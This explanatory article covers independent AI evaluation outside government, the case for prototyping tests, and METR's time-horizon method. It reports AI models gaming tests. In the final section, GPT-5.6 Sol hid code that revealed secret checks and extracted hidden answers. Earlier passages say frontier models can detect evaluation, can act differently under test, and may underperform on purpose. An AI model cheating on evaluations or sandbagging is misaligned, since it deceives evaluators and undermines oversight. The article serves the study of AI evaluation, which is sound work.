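# Independent AI measurement outside government, and whether it creates competition among evaluators

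## What is independent AI measurement?

Independent AI measurement is the testing of artificial intelligence systems by organisations that neither build those systems nor belong to a government. These organisations include nonprofits, universities and private firms. They set exams for language models, give hacking exercises to AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own), read developers' safety documents and publish at least part of what they find. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some supporters also see the work as a way to prototype measurements that governments could adopt later.

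Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a model called Heron, and a buyer guesses that Heron can fix between 40% and 95% of routine software bugs. A tester then gives Heron 400 such bugs, and it fixes 312, or 78%. If the 400 are a fair sample, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), about 2 percentage points, and the plausible range shrinks to roughly 74% to 82%. The buyer still does not know the exact rate and has learned nothing about other kinds of bug, but is much less uncertain about how often Heron can fix routine ones.

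Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time, for instance by giving the same bugs to every new version of Heron. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that monitoring matters because a finding about one version of a model needs review whenever the developer ships an update. Whittlestone and Clark give an example from face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM changed its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found significant disparities. Both studies were occasional, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce that kind of information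 continuously.

### Benchmark, evaluation, audit and standard

The 400 bugs are a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare systems. For example, a fix might count only if the repaired program passes a set of hidden checks. Heron's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, such as its tools, memory and retry rules. Heron will usually score higher with three attempts at each bug than with one. Once the best models fix nearly all 400 bugs, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

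An evaluation is any structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, and running a benchmark is one kind. Suppose people worry that Heron could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. The bug-fixing score is weak evidence about that. An evaluator might add a set of hacking tasks, ask security experts to probe the model for a week, and compare novices who have Heron with novices who have only a search engine. Someone then has to judge what the results show when taken together.

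An audit examines a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, and model tests may be only one part of it. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model it releases. Suppose Larkfield claims in Heron's system card that it tested the final version for hacking ability and that only twenty employees can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). An auditor would compare the dates in the test logs with the release date, look at the list of people with access, talk to the security staff and perhaps rerun some of the hacking tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of work as combining evaluation with verification, by which it means confirming whether a specific claim is true.

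Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the combination obscures a real difference. Running a hacking test produces a new fact about Heron, while reading Larkfield's logs and reasoning is analysis of existing facts. Shlegeris expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter for judging risk. He also doubts that the people who try to break into a company's systems need to work for the same organisation as those who write the overall assessment.

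A standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure or do something. It could set the number of attempts Heron gets at each bug, the tools it may use and the details a tester must report. One group's 78% would then mean the same as another's, though the standard itself provides no information about Heron. Auditors can work without a technical standard by checking whether Larkfield follows its own published policies or the law.

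People in the field use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In a footnote, it adds that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. Whittlestone and Clark call Gender Shades an audit, although the project tested products from the outside and never examined a company's records. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting public comment on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation should mean, in its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). A reader can therefore tell little from the word "audit" in a press release without knowing what the auditor did.

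### Who runs the test

Larkfield will test Heron first. Only Larkfield can test unfinished versions, see everything inside the model and take as long as it likes, but it also wants to sell Heron. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing group Humane Intelligence, objected in a workshop talk that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

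A paying customer has a narrower question, such as whether Heron suits a particular bank, which the bank can test on its own loan files. NIST's *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025) calls this validation, which requires knowledge of the particular use, and distinguishes it from verification, which checks that a product meets its specification. (Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for checking any claim.) The bank may learn something that no general benchmark could have shown, but it has little reason to publish it. The bank also has less information than it needs, because, as Kalkar and colleagues observe, companies that adopt AI rarely have the information they need from the developer to test it in their own setting.

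A government institute is a state body that tests AI systems, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States or the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. It can use secret knowledge of threats to design tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote in its first year or so, identifies this as the special contribution of state testers. The paper also acknowledges that independent tests give only a snapshot of a system, and that the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

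An outside evaluator is neither the developer nor part of a government. Many writers use "third party" for both outside evaluators and government institutes, and the term covers very different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are frontier developers, lists three. An outsider may confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same safety claim with its own methods, or supply expertise or extra staff when the developer is short of them. An evaluator doing this last job is close to being a contractor, and the Forum acknowledges that the job is less about checking safety claims.

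### Five questions about independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. This is a sensible ideal that few arrangements meet completely, so it helps to split it into five questions: who owns the evaluator, who pays it, who chooses the test, who controls access to the model, and who decides what to publish. Kalkar and colleagues find that the answer to most of these is currently largely the frontier developer, because it holds the data, the logs and the model.

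An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and distinguished control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. Evaluators who controlled only the design never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the paper's method, since its measure of independence includes the ability to keep testing without risk to one's infrastructure. Still, the distinction exists in practice. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

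Three invented arrangements for testing Heron show where the difficulties fall. The answers in the table are typical ones, and real contracts vary.

| | Nonprofit under a confidentiality agreement | University benchmark with Larkfield's money | Consultancy that also sells Larkfield other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the evaluator? | No one; a board runs it | The university | Partners or shareholders |
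| Who pays? | Donors | Larkfield | Larkfield, for the test and for the other work |
| Who chooses the test? | The nonprofit, within the agreement | The researchers | Both sides, by contract |
| Who controls access? | Larkfield | Larkfield, on the same terms as for any customer | Larkfield |
| Who decides what to publish? | The nonprofit, after Larkfield's review | The researchers | Both sides, by contract |

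The nonprofit seems independent in its ownership and funding, but Larkfield's review of its findings is a problem. Some secrecy is reasonable. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default but, as the AI Security Institute summarises it, allows evaluators to withhold such things as biological test questions or working methods for defeating safeguards. The key question is therefore whether the agreement lets Larkfield remove only secrets or conclusions as well. Even if Larkfield can remove only secrets, readers have to take the nonprofit's word when it reports that Heron seems safe based on facts it cannot disclose. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult.

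The nonprofit may also worry about whether developers will give it access again. How much this matters depends on what other work it does. Shlegeris says that Redwood could survive if developers stopped working with it officially. A group that only tests models before release would probably need their cooperation to survive.

Larkfield's money could influence the university's results even if nobody at Larkfield asks for a kinder one. Adan and colleagues, following the researcher Meredith Whittaker, describe how scholars who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, even without open censorship. Their scheme treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the giver cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treats computing credits from a provider as only partly so. By the same reasoning, a grant that Larkfield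 pays in full at the start is less of a worry than credits it can cancel next month. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions may also score higher than it would on unseen ones, so if Larkfield gets a copy of the questions with its sponsorship, rivals can fairly complain about Heron's score, however honest the researchers are.

The consultancy has the clearest conflict of interest, because it could lose its other contracts over a damaging finding, and those may be worth more than the test. Large firms are already entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with Accenture in 2026 on a full-service evaluation practice. A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared the situation to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and, according to the commenter, kept quiet about fraud because the client was too big to lose. Brundage and colleagues propose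 mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.

The consultancy's work still has some value, and the university's work is not sufficient on its own. The university's result is the easiest to trust on Heron's public behaviour because other people can repeat it, but the university has very little information about what happens inside Larkfield.

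### What different levels of access allow

Brundage and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and observe outputs. With gray-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internals, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or the raw numbers from which it computes the probability of each next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, architecture and training data.

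A public interface, meaning a website or a programming connection open to customers, gives black-box access, which is enough for many tests. Anyone with an account and a budget can test Heron on the 400 bugs. They can also count how often it refuses harmful requests, try to get past its refusals, or check whether it serves some groups of people worse than others, as Gender Shades did with face analysis.

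Outsiders are limited in how well they can test for dangerous abilities. If Heron declines to answer a hacking question, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it lacks the skill or is refusing, and needs a version with most of the safeguards off. Outsiders cannot test models that Larkfield uses internally and never sells. They may not even be sure exactly what they are testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that faults or configuration changes on the provider's side can degrade a model in ways that overall scores do not reveal, and advises testers to compare their results with published ones.

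Deeper access to the model also helps because outputs can mislead. An evaluator who can fine-tune Heron (train it a little further) may bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. One who can inspect its internal activity has a better chance of noticing that the model is doing badly on purpose. Developers can allow both without handing over a copy of the weights, by offering fine-tuning through an interface and letting evaluators work with the weights on company premises.

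Other questions are about Larkfield, such as whether it tested the version it shipped, whether its monitoring has caught any misuse, and whether managers pressed the safety team to sign off early. An evaluator can't answer these even with full access to Heron, and needs system logs, computing records, board minutes and interviews with staff. One way to get them is to use an embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to such arrangements in September 2026.

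Even then, the evaluator mostly sees what the company chooses to show. Somebody has to confirm that the company hasn't left out any training run, system or decision, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. They set out four levels of assurance for audits, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

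## Why build measurement outside government first?

An outside evaluator usually sees less of a model than its developer does, and it can't order anyone to show it more, as a government could. The main argument for letting outsiders go first anyway is that they can build prototypes. A prototype is a working trial of a measurement, which people run to learn whether it is feasible and informative before anyone has to use it. The argument has five premises:

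1. Governments lack timely information about AI and the technical staff to gather it.
2. Nobody knows in advance which tests work.
3. Running trials produces that knowledge.
4. A working test makes rules cheaper to write and to obey.
5. Visible success brings in more evaluators.

If all five hold, outsiders should start testing now, and governments can later adopt whatever proves useful. *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023) proposes roughly this order, first increasing the amount of measurement broadly and then coordinating it with what regulators and others want.

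The main texts come from people with similar interests. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposes prototyping a whole testing regime. In February 2026, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a group that builds tools for evaluating AI, wrote an essay on how better measurement and falling costs make governance possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, endorsed it that month in issue 446 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. A developer may gain if rules wait for evidence, and an evaluator gains if evaluation gets more funding. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they make the agreement weaker evidence for it than agreement among unconnected people would be.

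### Do governments lack information and staff?

Whittlestone and Clark complained in 2021 that governments manage the economy with regular figures such as inflation but learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was slow and ad hoc. Two years later, Clark wrote in a chapter that most governments' understanding of AI was declining just as companies were starting to deploy it on a large scale. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, add that the people who understand the technology best are mostly the ones building and selling it.

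Recent evidence from the United States fits this description. CAISI, the federal testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's and the British staff at more than three times the size. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

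But Whittlestone and Clark saw the shortage of staff as a reason for governments to hire. They wanted governments to set the objectives and own the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools, while contracting out some of the work. They expected this to produce results that fit the decisions officials face, bring in people who could advise the public sector on other technical questions, and let governments reuse the infrastructure without depending on outsiders. The paper proposes pilot projects too, but inside government, each with a clear policy need and a named official who wants the answer.

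Whittlestone and Clark also doubted that private measurement would last. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly competition to see how well robots could pick items from shelves and stow them. As they understood it, Amazon ended the competition because it was disappointed with the progress. A government that had relied on the competition to track robotics would have lost its source of data for reasons unrelated to its own needs.

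State capacity need not be very expensive either. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, a personal essay from 2023, Clark says a British testing body would need 15 to 20 people: six engineers to run the models and maintain the tests, five to ten people to build evaluations, two project managers, a communications officer and a leader. Clark feared that without such people, companies would capture the regulators and officials would end up "brainwashed by technical industry actors".

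The American centre has done a good deal of testing on its small budget. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. Its worst problems have been political. Transformer reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately.

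Political interference is a better reason to want outside evaluators than the staff shortage. A university can publish Heron's score on a hacking test whether or not the White House approves. Money and hiring could fix the shortage, but they would not give a government institute the same freedom.

An agency too short of staff to build a test probably also lacks the people to judge someone else's, so it would have to trust the outsider, or the developer, about which prototype to adopt. Even if outsiders go first, governments still need some of the capacity that Whittlestone and Clark asked for.

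This matters because the other four premises don't favour outsiders over government. A government with enough competent staff could run trials, learn from them and attract imitators just as well. NIST has started to do something like this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary, four-phase programme in which developers submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps out of their training. The first phase is a prototype, taking only a few outside models and tasks while the agency refines its methods.

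### Does anyone know which tests work?

In 2024, Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing before companies could deploy AI models widely. It also wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and that the way to find out was to prototype a testing regime and gather evidence.

Clark's taskforce essay gives a reason to believe this. Clark recalls hundreds of conversations with policymakers who assumed, for instance, that a well-developed set of tests for fairness already existed. In reality, Clark writes, the work ran into problems at every step. Existing tools were badly documented and easy to misuse, and new tests were expensive to develop.

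In October 2019, more than 150 experts met at Stanford to discuss how to measure AI, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) identified six central problems from over 40 presentations. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, still found that the immaturity of measurement obstructed the Biden administration's plans for buying AI.

This ignorance varies by area, though. Anthropic's post singles out national security as an area where testing was already useful and suited governments because of their secret knowledge of threats. For those risks, it would be odd to build measurement outside government first.

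A more suspicious reader might add that "nobody knows yet" is convenient for a developer to believe, because as long as it is true, there is nothing specific to require of Larkfield, and Larkfield can go on selling Heron. Anthropic's later position makes this reading less plausible for Anthropic. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no mature group of independent evaluators exists, but still proposes a law that would make the largest developers engage at least one evaluator within six months. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, and would publish its own view of the risks.

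This proposal also shows that governments can regulate early despite uncertainty about tests. A law can require Larkfield to let a qualified outsider examine Heron and choose the tests. The case for waiting applies only to laws that specify a particular test or passing score.

### What a trial teaches, and for how long

Anthropic wanted companies to begin with practice runs, sometimes under outside oversight. These would show whether a test works, whether it is feasible, and whether a third party can validate the result. The company also sketched a two-stage regime. A fast automated test would screen every covered model, erring on the side of false alarms, and experts would examine the models it flagged.

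A hypothetical example shows why such a scheme needs a trial. Suppose there are 20 models, and the fast test costs $5,000 per model while the expert test costs $200,000. Giving all 20 the expert test would cost $4 million. If the fast test flags eight models and only those get the expert test, the total is 20 × $5,000 + 8 × $200,000 = $1.7 million. The saving is worthwhile only if none of the 12 cleared models is dangerous, and the only way to check is to give some or all of them the expert test too.

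A trial that checks all of them costs $4.1 million, more than twice the cost of the scheme it tests. If the trial finds two dangerous models among the 12, the fast test has failed. No committee could have worked out in advance whether the fast test works, and no single company would gain much from paying for the trial.

Trials also show which of two problems a test is likely to have. A test that is easy to run but doesn't measure safety achieves nothing, as Anthropic pointed out, while an accurate test that is very hard to run favours the companies with the most money. Clark thought that even failed evaluations would be useful, because officials would learn from them how hard the work is.

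Who runs a trial affects what it can show. Anthropic counts its own Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype. The policy commits the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities and deploying only those that pass its safety tests. This prototype can show that a developer is able to run certain tests on schedule, but not that an outsider would have reached the same conclusion.

A bigger difficulty is that the knowledge may not last. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* applies to AI the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they are being assessed, they work towards the measure instead of its purpose. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included parts of several standard benchmarks, which made its scores on them harder to interpret. Volkswagen's engineers went further and wrote software that recognised an emissions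 test and changed how the car ran during the test. An AI model may do something similar without being told to, since there is now direct evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated.

Even a new test can mislead. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from a good score on olympiad problems, which cover only part of what such reasoning involves. Similarly, a trial may show that Heron fails 30 of 40 hacking tasks without showing that it is safe to sell.

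These objections count against the simplest version of the prototyping argument, in which outsiders perfect a test and then hand it to a government. If the test takes a year to build and the law takes two more, Larkfield may have had three years to train on the questions. A government would do better to adopt a procedure for replacing tests than to write one test into law. Trials may still be useful, since the essay on the measurement trap treats a decaying test as evidence about how developers and models adapt. It recommends using several evaluators with different incentives and having every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone revalidates it.

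### Does a working test make rules cheaper?

Steinhardt's essay makes this case with examples from other industries. American fuel economy standards became practical because regulators could run a car on rollers indoors and get a repeatable measurement of its fuel use. Continuous measurement of factory emissions made it practical to let companies trade permits to pollute. In each case, the rule could refer to a number that both regulators and companies could check.

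AI has much less of this. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found significant gaps between what governments wanted to do and the technical tools available to do it. Steinhardt gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which calls for frontier developers to use standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation methods. But without test suites that others can reproduce, the developers largely decide how to measure their own systems.

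Part of the reason is that evaluations are expensive. According to Steinhardt, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, often spends person-months on a single set, because people have to attempt the tasks for comparison and someone has to read through what the agents did. Steinhardt expects the price to fall with practice, as it did for solar panels. Once an evaluation is cheap enough, a developer might run it without being legally required to, and a law requiring it would meet less resistance. Steinhardt also hopes for tools that let an auditor inspect a model without being able to copy it, which would remove one of the developers' better reasons for refusing audits.

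One of the essay's examples is methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas operations. Infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space and traceable to particular operators. The EU then set standards for monitoring methane from imported fossil fuels.

Since Steinhardt wrote, the example has become less clear-cut. In November 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the duties on importers from January 2027 to January 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). Importers had warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel while conflict in the Middle East was raising prices. Parliament backed the delay by 341 votes to 224, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026) reported. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Methane Regulation has been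 postponed* also attributes the delay to strong opposition from industry and producer countries.

The satellites still worked, and they had made it cheaper to detect leaks and probably easier to write the law, but an importer still had to find suppliers who monitored their methane properly. Checking whether a company obeys a rule often costs much less than obeying it. If a $200,000 test showed that Heron was dangerous, Larkfield's main expense would be the months in which it couldn't sell Heron, and a cheaper test wouldn't reduce that expense.

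The comparison with methane also makes AI look easier to measure than it is. A satellite can measure a pipeline's emissions without the operator's permission, but an outsider needs Larkfield's permission to test Heron without its safeguards. AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested, which isn't a problem with methane.

Cheap tests can even be a danger. Anthropic says that regulations are hard to remove once passed. A legislature that wants to act quickly may adopt whichever test is ready, and companies could then spend years complying with a measure that is no longer informative. Whittlestone and Clark's pilots would reduce this risk by starting with a policy need and then seeking a measure to fit it.

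### Does success bring in more evaluators?

Supporters of prototyping say the least about the premise that one group's success will cause others to start. Anthropic predicted in 2024 that a mix of companies, universities and government bodies would end up doing the testing, and that their roles would become clearer as they ran different experiments. It didn't explain why one group's success would bring in others. It is plausible that a well-known result would prove the work is possible, attract donors and give newcomers a method to copy or criticise.

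Steinhardt and Clark both write as if fame won't be enough to build up measurement. METR's chart of how long a task AI agents can complete is among the best-known measurements in the field. Yet Steinhardt still describes the field as short of people, since the work is less glamorous than building more capable AI and requires both technical skill and a feel for governance. The shortage suggests that fame doesn't reliably draw people in. Clark thinks the field will probably need more philanthropic money too.

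Government can also be the first mover. Whittlestone and Clark note that Gender Shades built on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments didn't build measurement, the private sector would probably fund schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Some of what has happened since fits that prediction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or on vendors that they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the American centre's 40 evaluations and the academic work on public models, but developers do choose who tests their models in many of the cases that matter most. To address this, Anthropic suggests in its 2026 framework that a government agency rate evaluators and assign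 the best ones to developers at random.

The companies and nonprofits that run benchmarks may be right to recommend outside measurement, but they would also get work from a government that took their advice. ARC Prize (2025), which runs a well-known benchmark, urged the US government to draw on existing benchmarking organisations instead of building its own. Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, calls third-party evaluators the "backbone" of a good system and wants the government to commission tests before a crisis.

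The teams Clark has built to measure AI's risks and its effects on society and the economy are inside Anthropic, so they are part of the private measurement that he and Whittlestone expected to fill the gap. That alone doesn't show that their results serve Anthropic's interests. To judge the prediction, someone would have to compare privately funded tests with others and see whether the private ones avoid questions that are bad for business.

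### What evidence would settle the argument

Each premise could turn out to be wrong, and for each one it is possible to say roughly what that would look like.

| Premise | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lack information and staff | Institutes with good budgets still can't fill technical posts, and keep learning of new abilities from developers or outsiders | An institute with steady money and freedom to publish matches the best outsiders for speed and quality |
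| Nobody knows in advance which tests work | Experts do badly at predicting which proposed tests will give stable and useful results | Tests designed on paper mostly work as intended the first time |
| Trials produce that knowledge | Results from a trial predict how models behave after release, and a second team can reproduce them | Tests lose their connection with real behaviour before anyone can apply the lessons |
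| A working test makes rules cheaper | Governments write rules sooner where a test exists, and companies spend less on complying | Good, cheap tests sit unused for years, or the rules stall over costs that no test can reduce |
| Success brings in more evaluators | New groups start after a well-known result, build on it and find their own funding | New groups appear only when a grant or a law pays for them, or mostly do work that developers commission |

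The evidence on whether tests make rules easier to write and cheaper to obey will be the hardest to interpret. Governments tend to regulate what already worries them, and the same worries attract money for building tests, so a test may come before a rule without having helped to cause it. The most useful comparison would be between two risks that worry officials about equally, only one of which has a working test. In the methane case, a law passed but a deadline slipped, which gives some support to the claim that tests make rules easier to write and rather less to the claim that they make rules cheaper to obey.

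## How does an outside group build a working test?

To build a test, an outside evaluator chooses a property to measure, writes tasks that reveal it, and finds out how people do on them. It then chooses a harness, scores the runs, estimates the error, publishes the results, and starts again once the tasks become too easy for models. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, is a useful example of this process because METR releases its data and analysis code and has written at length about what might be wrong with its numbers.

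### Choosing the property and writing the tasks

Most benchmarks give a percentage of correct answers, which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is for a person, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

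An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR initially estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR introduced version 1.1 of the task suite in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. SWAA, a set of very short software tasks, supplies 66 of the 228. Another 157 come from HCAST, a broader collection, and five from RE-Bench, which has long problems in AI research engineering. Each task has to be a single piece of work that can't simply be split among several people, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as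 a one-hour task done a thousand times. Each task also needs a success criterion that a program can check.

Automatic checking lets evaluators score a thousand runs, but it also makes the tasks cleaner than most real work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these horizons from the models' scores on a separate composite index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion, but a gap in that direction would be expected from METR's findings about messy work.

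An outside group also has to decide how many of its tasks to publish. Publishing them lets others check the work, but a developer's next model may then train on the solutions, accidentally or deliberately. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and when it tests a model with downloadable weights, it looks for a hosting company that won't retain the data. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) left out the public tasks to see whether they were inflating its results. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some upwards, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

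This looks like a leak, though METR doubts it. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On one of its tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 always succeeded, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did very well on other tasks that reward gradual optimisation. The comparison can't distinguish a leak from a real skill that many of the public tasks happen to require. It does show that a handful of tasks can lower a twelve-hour estimate by almost five hours.

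### Timing people

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2), whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. Because these professionals know nothing about the project beforehand, METR compares them with new hires; an employee who knew the code would often be faster.

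Human timing is probably the most expensive part of the test. METR's researchers spent several years of combined work on the timings for HCAST and RE-Bench, and the set is still incomplete. Long tasks are the hardest to cover because someone has to pay an expert for days of work that may end in failure. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

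Neither kind of figure is precise. METR's March note puts 80% of individual human attempts within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks. If METR has 40 tasks that really take four hours, the ones it lists at ten hours are those it overestimated most, so the tasks listed as longest tend to be shorter than their listed lengths. METR thinks this exaggerates the horizons of the best models, perhaps by around 30%, but can't rule out anything from no effect to 60%.

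METR may also underestimate horizons by ignoring failed human attempts, since a task that defeated several professionals is probably harder than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the failures included, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

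*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raises a more basic objection, citing the success rate of METR's human testers. It proposes measuring how long tasks must get before people do better than the AI. This human-relative horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's. The measure would suit someone deciding when to replace a person with an agent, but it relies even more on the quality of the human testers, already the weakest part of the data.

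### Fixing the harness

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it picks a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the larger test set. Using separate development tasks keeps METR from tuning the harness to the test tasks.

METR runs each model six times on each task, for a total of roughly a thousand runs per model. The process takes at least one to two weeks, instead of the day it would take in theory, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs. METR doesn't charge for this work, but it reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

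In January 2026, METR moved from its own harness framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had a statistically significant difference in scores, and both scored higher under Vivaria. On the new, larger task suite, the three models that METR compared had almost the same horizons under both frameworks, with o3 at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

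Switching harnesses cut GPT-4o's measured horizon by a third. That is a large change given that the model stayed the same, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties in the measurement. The usual fix, which METR used, is to run the old and new harnesses side by side before switching and publish both sets of results.

### Scoring the runs

METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, but a program that checks for success can pass an attempt that involved cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs.

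OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A private test set does not protect against this, because the model finds the answers during the test.

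In its June evaluation, METR (2026) gave three results for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. It was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours but left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR didn't consider any of these results a robust measurement. It relied mainly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

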